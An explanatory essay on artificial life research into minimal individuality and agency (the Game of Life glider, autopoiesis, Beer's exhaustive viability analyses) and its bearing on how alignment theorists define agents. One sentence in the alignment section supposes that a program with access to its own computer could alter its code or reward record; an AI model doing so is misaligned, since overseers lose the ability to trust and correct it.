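# Artificial Life Research on Minimal Agency and Autonomy as a Precedent for Alignment Theory

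## Artificial life and the question of what an agent is

Artificial life is the study of life and lifelike behaviour by building it in software, robots or chemistry. Its researchers simulate creatures that grow, forage or copy themselves, build robots that steer by simple reflexes, and try to assemble cells from non-living molecules. Since the 1970s, some of them have also used very simple simulated agents to address the philosophical question of exactly what makes something an individual, an autonomous system or an agent. Theorists of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) later needed to define the same concepts, and some tested their definitions in the same simple simulations.

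### Studying life by building it

The field took its name from a workshop that Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, organised at Los Alamos National Laboratory in September 1987. About 160 people from biology, physics, computer science, anthropology and other fields spent five days showing one another their models. Much of the work was older than the workshop. *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (Dorin and Stepney, 2024) dates it from the 1950s through the 1980s, and *Artificial life* (Bedau) traces the ideas to two mathematicians of the 1940s. John von Neumann designed a pattern on a grid that could build a copy of itself, and Norbert Wiener applied information theory and the study of self-regulation to living things. *Introduction to Artificial Life for People who Like AI* (Sinapayen, 2019) adds Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran evolution on military-grade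 computers in the early 1950s.

In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Langton argued that biologists have only one example of life to study, because everything alive on Earth shares a common descent. A feature that all organisms have might be essential to life or might be an accident that they all inherited, and observing them cannot show which. Langton concluded that since organisms with a different chemistry are unlikely to turn up soon, researchers would have to make the other examples themselves. He called the subject "life as it could be".

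The usual method is to work from the bottom up. The programmer writes rules for many small parts, each of which responds only to what is near it, and then runs the program to see what the whole does. Craig Reynolds showed simulated birds at the 1987 workshop that followed a few instructions about avoiding obstacles, not bumping into neighbours and not straying too far from them. They flew as a flock. In one run the flock divided to pass a pillar, and one bird hit the pillar, fluttered and struggled along behind; Reynolds had scripted none of it. Bedau contrasts this with the traditional AI of the time, in which a central controller had access to the whole state of the system and made the decisions. (In models like Reynolds's, "agent" often means no more than one of the parts that the programmer simulates individually. The definitions at issue here ask for a good deal more than that.)

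Langton also held what he called the strong claim, that people would eventually build real life and not merely models of it. That hasn't happened in software. In *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, Stepney (2025) finds no virtual system that meets all of her requirements for life, though she allows that some are arguably "partially alive". Langton's attempt to say what the models lacked is interesting whether or not the strong claim is true. He pointed out that reproducing and responding to stimuli doesn't make a machine alive, any more than being black makes an object a raven. He thought the missing element was purpose. An organism uses its functions for its own ends, while an artefact's purpose comes from its maker. He expected that machines which reproduced and evolved could also come to have purposes of their own. Whether or not he was right, his account depends on what makes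 an end the system's own, which is a question about agents.

### The Game of Life and the glider

The field's best-known toy world, the Game of Life, is seventeen years older than the workshop. According to LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life*, the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised it while trying to simplify von Neumann's self-copying machine. Gardner (1970) introduced the game to readers of *Scientific American* in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together, in discrete steps, by a rule that depends only on nearby cells.

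In the Game of Life the grid is square and endless, and each cell is on or off. A cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The whole rule is this:

- An off cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.
- An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it switches off.

The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *2D CA Glider Database* abbreviates this rule to B3/S23, for birth on three live neighbors and survival on two or three. Once someone has chosen the starting pattern, the rule determines everything that follows, with no randomness and no further input from a player.

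The glider is a pattern of five cells. Here it runs through four steps, with # for on and a dot for off:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one neighbour on, so they switch off. Two off cells, one directly above the left end of that row and one just below its middle, have exactly three neighbours on, so they switch on. Every later step also switches two cells off and two on. The shape at step 2 is a mirror image of the shape at step 0, and step 3 mirrors step 1, which is why LifeWiki counts four phases but only two shapes. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower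 and one cell to the right.

No cell stays on from the first frame to the last. The two frames have only one position in common, and the cell there turned off at step 3 and on again at step 4. So the thing people see moving across the screen is not any particular set of cells, and it does not appear in the rule.

### Dynamical systems and evolutionary algorithms

Artificial life researchers mostly describe such things as dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. The Game of Life is one, and so is a pendulum, whose state is two continuously changing numbers, its angle and its speed. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in. A ten-by-ten Game of Life board whose edges join up has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a run of the game is a path through this space.

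An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that many different starting points lead to. Those starting points are its basin of attraction. Every run on a finite board ends in a cycle, because the number of possible states is finite and the rule always produces the same result from the same state. Bedau explains the attractors of random networks of on/off switches in this way. A lone glider on the ten-by-ten board returns to its starting state after forty steps. The simplest case is the block, a two-by-two square of on cells, which never changes because each of its cells has three on neighbours and no off cell nearby has more than two.

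A perturbation is a disturbance to the state, whether an experimenter imposes it or something else in the same world causes it. If one cell of a block is switched off, the rule restores it at the next step, but if two are switched off, the remaining pair vanishes. The glider is more fragile, at least under this kind of damage. If the middle cell of its row of three is switched off at step 0, the board is empty two steps later.

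The same vocabulary covers agents that sense and move. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, each affecting how the other changes. On this view, behaviour is a property of the pair, and one can't infer it from the agent alone. Beer called an agent well adapted if the paths of the joint system satisfy a given constraint. For a simulated insect, the constraint might be that its energy never reaches zero.

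Researchers often use an evolutionary algorithm to produce agents worth studying. They encode candidate designs as strings, like chromosomes, and start from a random population. A fitness function scores every candidate. The program then replaces low scorers with altered copies of high scorers, some randomly mutated and some combining pieces of two parents, and repeats this for many generations. In Bedau's example, the task is to find a short route between two cities, and the fitness is one divided by the route's length. The researcher chooses the fitness function but doesn't design the solution, so an evolved agent, one whose controller came from such a search, can work in a way that nobody planned. This makes it a less biased test case for a definition of agency than an agent built with that definition in mind.

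### Why alignment theorists want a definition

Agency matters in AI because a system that tries to bring about an outcome is more likely to succeed than one that doesn't try. A very capable system trying for the wrong outcome is therefore dangerous in a way that a merely faulty one isn't. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a post by alignment researchers, starts from this argument. The researchers hope that a better understanding of agency will help people avoid mistakenly building capable systems that work against them, and correct course if they do. Defining an agent as something that acts in pursuit of its goals doesn't help, because "acts" and "goals" are as unclear as "agent".

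The standard formal answer is the expected utility maximiser. This is an agent with a set of available actions *a*, a probability *P*(*o* | *a*) for each outcome *o* given each action, and a number *U*(*o*) for how much it values each outcome. It takes the action with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *P*(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*).

Suppose a robot can stay beside a charger that gives 10 units of energy for certain, or cross the room to one that gives 30 but works a quarter of the time. If it values only energy, staying is worth 10 and crossing is worth 7.5, so it stays. (Von Neumann turns up here as well. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern he proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some such *U*.)

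This is a very good account of how to choose but a much weaker test for agents, because it presupposes a chooser with options, and because almost anything passes given enough freedom in picking *U*. The glider is a perfect maximiser if *U* assigns 1 to moving diagonally and 0 to everything else, and so is a rock if *U* assigns 1 to lying still instead.

Practical work on AI avoids the problem by deciding in advance where the agent is. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the agent receives an observation and a reward at each step and returns an action, which changes the environment. Nothing else passes between the agent and the environment. Alignment researchers call this separation a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. It suits a chess program better than a robot, which can run down its own battery or knock its own camera out of line.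 A program with access to the computer it runs on might also change its own code or the record of its reward, neither of which is defined as part of the environment.

An embedded agent is part of its environment, with no given boundary between the two. It is made of the same stuff as everything else and obeys the same rule. This makes it unclear, for example, whether a glider in the Game of Life is only its five on cells or also includes some of the off cells around them, two of which are about to switch on. It is also unclear what the glider would have done somewhere else, since only one thing ever happens in a deterministic world. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* observes that this question has no meaning until somebody defines an operation for moving a pattern into different surroundings. The paper aims to work without a boundary, on the grounds that people probably won't be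 able to enforce one on highly capable agents in general, and that agents might emerge inside systems where nobody designed an interface.

The artificial life researchers who met at Los Alamos in 1987 had already noticed that most of their models had a clear boundary between creature and environment, and that in nature this boundary is often extremely hard to draw.

### Testing definitions in small worlds

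Alignment researchers use the word "deconfusion" for turning a vague but important concept into one clear enough to reason with. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* takes a concept that has no technical definition, proposes one, and tests it on small examples. Artificial life researchers had been doing much the same for longer. Randall Beer's *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* examines the glider to clarify an older theory of living things and identify its open problems. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, still treats the update rule as a kind of physics and the glider as a toy individual.

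Definitions of an individual are easy to test in the Game of Life because every cell is visible at every step. If an individual is a set of cells that stay on together, a glider doesn't qualify, since some of its cells turn off within four steps. If an individual is any pattern that recurs, possibly in a new place, a glider qualifies, but so do two gliders a thousand cells apart travelling in the same direction, because the pair also recurs every four steps. Hardly anyone would call the pair one individual, so the definition needs a further condition, perhaps that the parts affect one another. These problems can be found in a few minutes, whereas with bacteria a researcher could spend years wondering whether the definition or the measurements were wrong. For something as small as a glider, a researcher can even work through the possible disturbances and identify which ones destroy it, as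 Beer did in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*.

A general definition that gives an absurd result for a glider is in trouble, however well it works elsewhere. Success is harder to interpret. A definition may give sensible results for every small pattern only because the toy world lacks whatever would have caused difficulty. The Game of Life differs from living things in at least one relevant way. Bedau notes that changing a single cell often destroys all the higher-level organisation in the Game of Life, whereas the organisation of living things is quite robust. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* aims for examples that are simple enough to yield insight but still retain the essential features of agency. Studying the grid more closely cannot show whether a given example retains them.

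For about half a century, artificial life researchers have tested definitions of individuals, autonomy and agency this way on gliders, simulated cells and evolved agents. What does their experience show about how much such tests can settle?

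## Self-production as a definition of an individual

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed one of the oldest of these definitions while trying to say what makes a thing alive. They defined a living thing as a network of processes that makes itself, and named this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production". Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, sorts the more common answers into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristics such as growth, metabolism and self-replication. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis that extends Beer's work on the Game of Life, points out problems with both kinds of list, since a random mixture of biomolecules isn't alive, and a mule is alive but can't reproduce.

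### The definition

An autopoietic system, in Maturana and Varela's definition of 1980, is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. The components have to do two things:

1. By interacting, they keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the system a distinct unit in space, by fixing where the network exists.

In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer calls these conditions self-production and self-individuation, where self-individuation means that the system builds and maintains its own boundary. The standard example is a single cell, whose processes are chemical reactions and whose components are molecules. Some reactions make the enzymes that other reactions need, and some make the lipids of the membrane, which keeps the mixture from diffusing away.

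Operational closure is a more general condition, defined without reference to chemistry or space. A network of processes is operationally closed if every process in it is enabled by at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. A closed network can still take things in from outside, as a cell takes in sugar. De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009), in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, see no obstacle to applying the idea to artificial systems. If the definition also requires the network to be connected, the pair of gliders a thousand cells apart counts as two individuals, because processes enable one another within each glider but not between them.

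Maturana and Varela distinguished a thing's organisation from its structure. The structure is its actual parts and all the relations among them. The organisation is the smaller set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is. A bacterium constantly replaces its molecules, so its structure keeps changing, but it remains the same individual until its parts no longer realise its organisation, at which point it dies. Beer counts sixteen arrangements of cells that realise the glider's organisation: two forms, each left- or right-handed, each in four orientations. In Maturana and Varela's theory, which relations count as the organisation always depends on the distinctions an observer draws. As Gaul notes, the same animal can realise the organisation of this particular dog, of a dog and of a mammal.

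### Self-organisation, self-repair and reproduction

People often confuse autopoiesis with other ideas. One is self-organisation, in which order arises from local interactions without a central controller. Reynolds's simulated birds organise themselves into a flock, but the flock doesn't produce birds. Another is self-amplification. Battle gives the example of a chemical explosion, a runaway chain reaction that isn't alive. An explosion uses up its fuel and leaves no network behind.

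Self-repair, the ability to recover from damage, is different from self-production. A robot that fits itself with a spare wheel has repaired itself, but it didn't make the wheel. A system can also count as autopoietic while being bad at repair. Cika, Cohen and colleagues, in *Resilient Life*, applied various disturbances to a large number of Game of Life patterns that they classed as autopoietic, and found that the patterns rarely recovered.

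The definition doesn't include reproduction. Gaul's reason is that something must already be an individual before it can be reproduced, and Beer describes reproduction as an additional complication. A sterile mule therefore meets the definition, but a car factory doesn't, because its production processes make cars rather than the factory itself. Maturana and Varela used the word "allopoietic" for systems like the factory, whose operation results in something other than their own organisation.

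### The 1974 model

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, published a computer simulation of a minimal system that was supposed to meet the definition. Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, traces its inspiration to von Neumann and Conway. Like the Game of Life it runs on a square grid, but each square is either empty or holds one of three kinds of particle, called substrate, catalyst and link. Substrate is the raw material, and links are the building blocks of a membrane. The particles move about at random, and the simulated chemistry has four main rules:

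- Production: two substrate particles beside the catalyst can fuse into a link. The catalyst itself doesn't change.
- Bonding: a link can bond to at most two other links, so links join into chains, and a chain can close into a loop. Bonded links stop moving.
- Decay: any link, bonded or free, can break down at random into two substrate particles.
- Passage: substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and free links can't.

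When a chain of links closes around the catalyst, it forms a membrane that substrate can still seep through. The catalyst turns the substrate into new links, which drift around inside because they can't get out. Eventually a link in the membrane decays and leaves a gap. If a free link reaches the gap before the catalyst escapes through it, the link bonds to the two loose ends and repairs the membrane. De Loor and colleagues describe a circle in which the cell can regenerate because the catalyst is inside it, and the catalyst stays inside because the cell regenerates.

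The field's founding example illustrates self-production well, except that no rule produces the catalyst, which has to be there at the start and never decays. Gaul lists whether the network must produce all of its components among the unsettled questions about the definition. If it must, the founding example does not meet the definition.

In the 1990s, the engineer Barry McMullin set out to rebuild the model with more modern software. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) found that the main cause was an interaction that the simulation needed but the 1974 paper didn't mention, which they called chain-based bond inhibition. Roughly, a free link doesn't bond while it is close to an intact stretch of chain. Without that rule, the free links inside the membrane bond into short chains, which can't move,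 so few free links are left to reach a gap when one opens. McMullin and Varela called the rule critical, and they found it only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

So for 23 years the best-known demonstration of autopoiesis depended on a rule that its readers couldn't have known about. The omission doesn't refute the definition, because bond inhibition is a local rule that applies everywhere on the grid, like the other rules, and the rebuilt model did produce membranes that formed spontaneously and persisted. But the verbal account of the model, in which substrate comes in, links form and the gap closes, had seemed complete. Only running the program shows that the supply of loose links will run out without bond inhibition. *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata* (Gaul, 2024) similarly criticizes the theory as a whole for developing largely verbally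 and neglecting formal versions of ideas such as "process" and "organisation".

### Precariousness

Closure alone allows some trivial networks. In a cellular automaton where an on cell always stays on, drawing an arrow from each cell to every neighbour whose update formally takes it as an input produces a network full of loops, even though each on cell would stay on without the others. Gaul finds the same problem in the original definition of autopoiesis, which allows networks whose processes don't really depend on one another.

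The usual way to repair the definition is to add precariousness, the condition that the processes would stop or run down without the network. This condition comes from enaction, an approach to cognition that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the enactive additions as extensions of the original theory, or perhaps even departures from it.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of fragility that "precariousness" might cover and illustrate each with a glider. Roughly, systemic fragility means that a whole system can fall apart when something disturbs it, processual fragility means that a process can stop when the other processes stop, and thermodynamic fragility means that material can degrade without a supply of energy. A vase is systemically fragile because it breaks if someone drops it, but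 it isn't processually fragile, since neither half needs the other to go on existing. Precariousness as defined above is about processes, so a vase isn't precarious.

The 1974 model only partly passes this test. Its membrane is precarious, because links decay and only the network replaces them. Production is not strictly precarious, because a catalyst in open substrate keeps making links without a membrane around it, which is how a membrane starts to form. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) finds precariousness in hurricanes and sand dunes, notes that they tend to form distinct individuals, and treats life as an extreme case of something found elsewhere in nature. This is a problem if precariousness is meant to distinguish living things, but much less of one if it is only meant to define an individual.

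### The block and the blinker

McMullin had already asked about much simpler cases before he rebuilt the model. In The Observer (1993), an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, he invited readers to state the structure, organisation and boundary of three Game of Life patterns, and to say whether each was closed and whether it was autopoietic. The patterns were the glider, the block and the blinker, a row of three on cells:

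```
block        blinker      blinker
             step 0       step 1
. . . .      . . . . .    . . . . .
. # # .      . . . . .    . . # . .
. # # .      . # # # .    . . # . .
. . . .      . . . . .    . . # . .
             . . . . .    . . . . .
```

The blinker's middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each and switch off, while the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and switch on. The horizontal row becomes vertical, and one step later it is horizontal again.

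The replies disagreed. Conor Doherty thought all three patterns were closed, and that the blinker and glider were autopoietic "informatically". He thought the block, however, had nothing like a metabolism and was "more like a rock". Randy Whitaker, who edited The Observer, thought none of them was autopoietic, because the computer keeps the patterns going and they don't produce their own components. He added that on another day he would probably have given slightly different answers.

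Beer defines the terms for this world, treating the update rule as its physics. The reactants of a process are a cell and its eight neighbours, and the product is the cell's next state. One process enables another if its product is among the other's reactants at the next step. Production processes switch a cell on, destruction processes switch it off, and two kinds of maintenance process keep it on or keep it off. A pattern's boundary is the set of off cells that touch it. The block and the blinker each have twelve boundary cells. Nothing further out can affect an on cell without first changing a cell in the boundary.

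Each on cell of the block has a process with nine reactants, namely the cell itself, the other three on cells and five boundary cells. The block's own processes produced all nine at the previous step, and the new product becomes a reactant for its neighbours. Some reactants of the boundary processes lie outside the block, but these processes also depend on the on cells and feed back into them. So the network is closed and has a boundary. Beer first analysed the glider this way and, according to Turney, later extended the analysis to still lifes (patterns that never change, like the block) and oscillators such as the blinker. Beer claims only that the networks "satisfy an interpretation" of the two conditions.

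Many people will think a definition is too weak if a block meets it. Restoring a missing cell is the only thing the block does that anyone would compare to eating or healing.

One reply is that the block is less like a rock than it looks. Doherty described its organisation as rules that don't depend on neighbouring states, but the rules of the Game of Life do. An on cell with no on neighbours lasts a single step. Each cell of the block survives each step only because the other three are on, so the on cells are precarious in the relevant sense. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the boundary. Off cells in an empty region stay off by themselves, so the block's twelve boundary cells would be off even if the block had never existed. The block makes most of them easier to switch on, because a cell needs three on neighbours to switch on and a cell along the block's side already has two.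 The membrane of the 1974 model, by contrast, exists only because the network makes it. The blinker and the glider have the same sort of boundary as the block, so the worry isn't confined to static patterns.

A stricter definition of "production" could instead require the network to make something new. The block would then fail, because its on cells only stay on, while the blinker and the glider would pass. This matches Doherty's remark about metabolism. But the rule recomputes every cell's state at each step, so an on cell that stays on could be either the same component persisting or an identical replacement, and nothing in the Game of Life determines which description is correct.

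A stricter view excludes all three patterns. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability, and stress the role of materiality in the theory. According to Gaul, Maturana eventually held that autopoiesis could exist only among molecules. This view excludes the block, but it also excludes the 1974 model and gives up much of the definition's original appeal, which was that it didn't depend on what a living thing is made of. Whitaker's argument about the computer has a similar difficulty. A power cut would end a glider, but a bacterium doesn't keep the laws of chemistry running either. If the update rule plays the part of those laws, the glider needs no more outside help than the bacterium does.

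The remaining option is to count the block as an individual. Autopoiesis was meant to determine which processes belong to an individual and when that individual has ceased to exist, and it gives usable answers to both questions for a block. Being an individual in this sense doesn't imply that the block acts, or that anything is good or bad for it. Later writers who sought to define agency kept individuality as one condition and added others.

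## The glider as a fully worked example of an individual

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has studied the glider as an individual since 2004. He and his colleagues can now list every cell that belongs to it and every arrangement of nearby cells that it survives from one step to the next, something nobody can do for a bacterium. Gaul, whose thesis Beer supervised, found that analysts of the other spatial models of self-production, including the one from 1974, described the chemistry but never wrote out the network of processes that makes up the individual.

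### Which cells belong to it

Beer found the sixteen arrangements that count as a glider by checking all 512 ways to fill a three-by-three square. He calls the two basic forms the wedge (step 0 in the glider run shown earlier) and the rocket (step 1). A glider on an empty grid alternates between the two.

This check assumes that the cells around the pattern are off. When surrounded by other on cells, the same five on cells don't travel, because each cell's next state depends on all eight of its neighbours. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Beer therefore treated the off cells that touch an on cell as part of the glider. Gaul supports this with the extreme case of a grid where every cell is on. The five on cells of a glider are then present at every position, so under a definition that ignored the off cells, there would be gliders everywhere.

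Counted this way, a glider has 22 cells, five on and seventeen off. Here is the wedge with the 24 cells that immediately surround it:

```
  e e e e e
  e . . . b e
e a . # . . e
e . . . # . e
e . # # # . e
e . . . . . e
e e e e e e e
```

The cells marked # are on, and the dots are the glider's own off cells. The letters mark the environment, whose cells can be on or off. (The cells *a* and *b* are ordinary environment cells that happen to matter a lot.)

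### Sixteen million surroundings

In 2014 Beer tested which surroundings a glider can survive by trying all 2<sup>24</sup> (16,777,216) patterns of its 24 environment cells. He put each pattern around a wedge, left the rest of the grid off, ran the rule for one step and checked whether there was still a glider. He then did the same for the rocket. He did not need to test the other fourteen configurations separately, because rotating or reflecting a glider together with its surroundings rotates or reflects the result in the same way.

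Of these patterns, 99.57% destroyed the wedge and 99.87% destroyed the rocket. A single on cell can be enough. Suppose *b* is on and the rest of the environment is off. The off cell diagonally below and to the left of *b* already has two other on neighbours, so with *b* it has three and switches on. After one step, six cells are on, and they don't form a glider.

Beer gave every pattern equal weight, so these percentages don't measure how often gliders die in an ordinary run of the game. On average, half the cells in these patterns are on, whereas a random starting board soon becomes much sparser.

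The survivors are more interesting. Beer grouped them by what the glider becomes, and named the six resulting classes after the colours of the arrows in his diagram:

| Class | Acts on | Patterns | Next shape | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Rocket | Unchanged |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Wedge | Unchanged |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Rocket | Reversed |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Rocket | Reversed |
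| Gray | Rocket | 15,456 | Wedge | Unchanged |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Rocket | Reflected horizontally or vertically |

The black and gray classes include the empty environment, and a glider that meets a pattern from either class does exactly what it would have done alone. Of the patterns that a wedge survives, only about one in nine are black, and more than half turn the wedge around.

The rule determines which patterns belong to each class. In the brown class, the wedge becomes a rocket heading the other way. The off cell diagonally below and to the right of *a* has three on neighbours and would normally switch on. Here it has to stay off, so *a* must be on to give it a fourth. By similar reasoning, six environment cells, including *b*, must be off, and another six can take only four of their 64 possible patterns. The remaining eleven can be on or off, which gives 4 × 2<sup>11</sup>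 = 8,192 patterns, the same number the exhaustive test found.

Maturana and Varela used the term "cognitive domain" for all the interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. For the glider, this is a graph with sixteen nodes, one for each configuration, and arrows for the six classes. The glider's response depends on its own state as well as its surroundings. Every blue pattern destroys a rocket, and every green pattern destroys a wedge. Only 1,148 patterns destroy neither.

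All the classes except black and gray need at least two separate groups of on cells in the environment. Two gliders that meet in an otherwise empty grid can destroy each other, but neither can turn the other, because each touches the other on one side only. If both survive, they continue as they would have without the encounter. Beer found a case where two gliders altered each other's next shape and then travelled on together, but it needed extra on cells nearby.

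### Structural coupling

An experimenter who could choose new surroundings at every step could take a glider from any of its sixteen configurations to any other in at most four steps. In an actual run, the surroundings instead change by the same rule as the glider, and the glider affects them too. Maturana and Varela called this mutual influence structural coupling, which lasts as long as the individual survives it.

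Letting the whole grid run undisturbed narrows the possibilities a great deal. Beer did this with the 72,440 patterns that a wedge survives for one step, and only 4,458 of them left a glider after the second step, 2,362 after the fifth, and 2,241 beyond the tenth. The graph allows 208 five-step paths from a given wedge, but only five occurred. From the third step on, every surviving glider behaved as it would have on an empty grid. The five paths never merge, so an observer who sees the glider's configuration at a given step can work out which classes of pattern it has been through. This record of its past would be a kind of memory if anything in the glider used it.

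Finding more varied histories requires including more of the glider's surroundings. The next ring out has 32 cells, and the two rings together have 2<sup>56</sup> possible patterns, about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so Beer could only sample them. One glider in his sample went through blue, brown, gray, blue and blue before it fell apart. Another went through blue, blue and orange, which turned it back once, and then moved away permanently, leaving a block behind.

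*Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2020) adds an interaction graph for the environment, which records how the rest of the grid responds to the glider. For a sufficiently small grid, Beer worked out every possible glider life, meaning every history that both the glider's graph and the environment's graph allow. He also located these lives among all the state changes of the whole grid. What a glider actually does depends on the grid it lives in, even though what it can survive in principle depends only on the glider.

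### Deriving the limits of survival

The exhaustive test shows which surroundings destroy a glider, but it doesn't use the idea of a self-producing network. In 2024, Beer and colleagues set out to derive the same result from the network. Biologists who simulate cells usually impose the limits of survival from outside, for example by declaring a model cell dead when a chemical's concentration falls below a chosen level. *Intrinsic Viability in the Game of Life*, a summary of the project, objects that this leaves the observer to decide what counts as death. The glider offers an alternative because it can actually fall apart.

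The derivation starts with the process network. As with the block, the reactants of each process are a cell and its eight neighbours. At the glider's edge, some of those neighbours belong to the environment, and their states are unknown until the glider's surroundings are specified. Beer leaves these states blank and calls the result a partial process. The full network has 352 processes, one for each of the 22 cells in each of the sixteen configurations, and 5,912 links from processes to the processes they enable.

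Gaul's breakdown of the 352 processes shows how exposed the glider is to its environment. The outcome is certain for 96 of them: 48 keep a cell on, 32 switch a cell off and 16 keep a cell off. The other 256 are partial, meaning their outcome is not certain. Cells switch on only through partial processes, so the environment can interfere with every birth the glider depends on. Of the partial processes, 32 enable nothing else in the network, and Beer and colleagues describe the products of these processes as waste that the glider sheds as it moves. The remaining 320 processes form the closed part of the network, which has 5,608 links.

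The second stage, the spatial embedding, recovers the layout, which the network doesn't record, by fitting the processes together like jigsaw pieces. Each process fixes the relative positions of nine cells, and two processes that enable the same third process have to fit around it. An algorithm merges the pieces that agree until no more can be merged. The sixteen assemblies that remain are the sixteen glider configurations.

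The third stage replaces each assembly with its configuration and combines all the links between two configurations into a single arrow. The result is the same graph of sixteen nodes and six classes that Beer had found by brute force ten years earlier. This match is good evidence that the derivation is correct, but weaker evidence for the theory of autopoiesis, because both methods start from the same update rule and the same decision about which cells are part of the glider.

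The last stage turns the graph into limits of survival, which the paper calls the intrinsic viability constraint. For this the second ring of cells has to be included. When a glider moves, it takes over some cells that were in the first ring, and their new states depend partly on the second. The glider's 22 cells, the 24 around it and the next 32 make 78, with 2<sup>78</sup> possible configurations:

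| Configurations of the 78 cells | Number |
|---|---|
| A glider at the centre that is still a glider after one step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A glider at the centre that the next step destroys | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider at the centre | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The first two rows make up the glider's viability region, the set of states in which it still exists. Beer and colleagues call the first row the region's interior and the second its boundary. The boundary makes up more than 99.8% of the region, so it is not the thin edge around a safe area that the word suggests.

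About 0.13% of the configurations with a glider are in the interior. In the 2014 test, the wedge survived 0.43% of patterns and the rocket 0.13%. Those figures measure something different from the later count, because the 2014 test kept the second ring off, while the later count includes everything the second ring might do.

A glider in the interior can move to the boundary when something from further out reaches the second ring. From the boundary, it can only leave the region. A configuration with no glider can enter the region when a glider forms from debris.

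### What the derivation changes

The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby described survival in terms of essential variables, quantities such as temperature that must stay within limits. Researchers normally fix the list of these variables in advance. Beer and colleagues conclude that no fixed list would work for a glider, because the cells that matter change with each transition and some of them are in the environment. For instance, when a wedge makes its ordinary black transition, the five environment cells along the top of the diagram can be on or off without affecting the result, because they touch no cell that will be part of the glider one step later. Cells *a* and *b* must both be off for that transition, but *a* must be on for a brown one.

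The conclusion is convincing for the glider, but it is less clear how far it applies to organisms, because a glider replaces its whole structure at every step and moves into cells that were outside it. A mammal's body temperature, by contrast, matters whichever way the mammal is walking.

The derivation also depends partly on the observer's choice of standard. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organisation, however briefly. They acknowledge that the boundary would be different under a more lenient standard that let an individual survive if it re-formed immediately. By the strict standard, a block that loses one cell and regains it at the next step has died, and a new block has replaced it. Nor does a glider survive the tricks that Game of Life enthusiasts use to redirect it. In every case Beer examined, the trick destroys the glider and makes another a few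 steps later. Whether that is one glider or two can't be determined from the rule of the game alone, but once somebody has chosen a standard, everything else follows.

Beer and colleagues expected the method to work for other patterns in the Game of Life and for similar grids. Gaul has since applied it to a family of automata with larger neighbourhoods. In one of these, each cell's next state depends on the 11-by-11 square around it, and one moving pattern has a network of 1,539 processes and 137,323 links. Gaul also extended the theory to a version with continuous space. The derivation failed for some versions of the blinker, whose networks left out cells the blinker needed. Gaul attributes this to peculiarities of these automata, in which components can't move and last only one step.

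### What a glider lacks

A glider does nothing to stay in existence. It has no store of energy that could run low, and no state in which it is damaged but still a glider. Even the figure of sixteen configurations overstates how many states it has. Beer points out that orientation and handedness are visible only from outside, so from the glider's own perspective it has just two states, wedge and rocket, and the six classes reduce to four.

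The glider also has no way to avoid danger. Whether the next step will destroy it can depend on cells in the second ring, which can't affect it until it is too late. Beer and colleagues use this to challenge the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argued that self-production isn't enough without what he called adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its own viability. They ask how a system could regulate itself by limits it can't detect. They also note that a system can manage with a proxy. A bacterium that swims towards sugar, for example, doesn't need to detect the point at which it would starve. The glider has no proxy, and no response that would make use of one.

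Gaul's more general objection to adaptivity is that the viability constraint already accounts for everything the system can do, so no action could save a system that the constraint classes as doomed. This is true of any system that follows fixed laws, including the bacterium, but one can still distinguish a bacterium that seeks out food from one that only absorbs what drifts past. Gaul accepts that distinction as a fact about behaviour and agrees that self-production alone doesn't explain it.

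Beer has argued that there is slightly more to a glider than whether it survives. In its wedge form, a glider can survive more than three times as many surroundings as in its rocket form, so what happens to it now affects its prospects later. He takes this as an implicit valuation of its situation. That seems too generous, because a pencil standing on its end is also more precarious than one lying flat, and we would not say that the pencil values lying flat.

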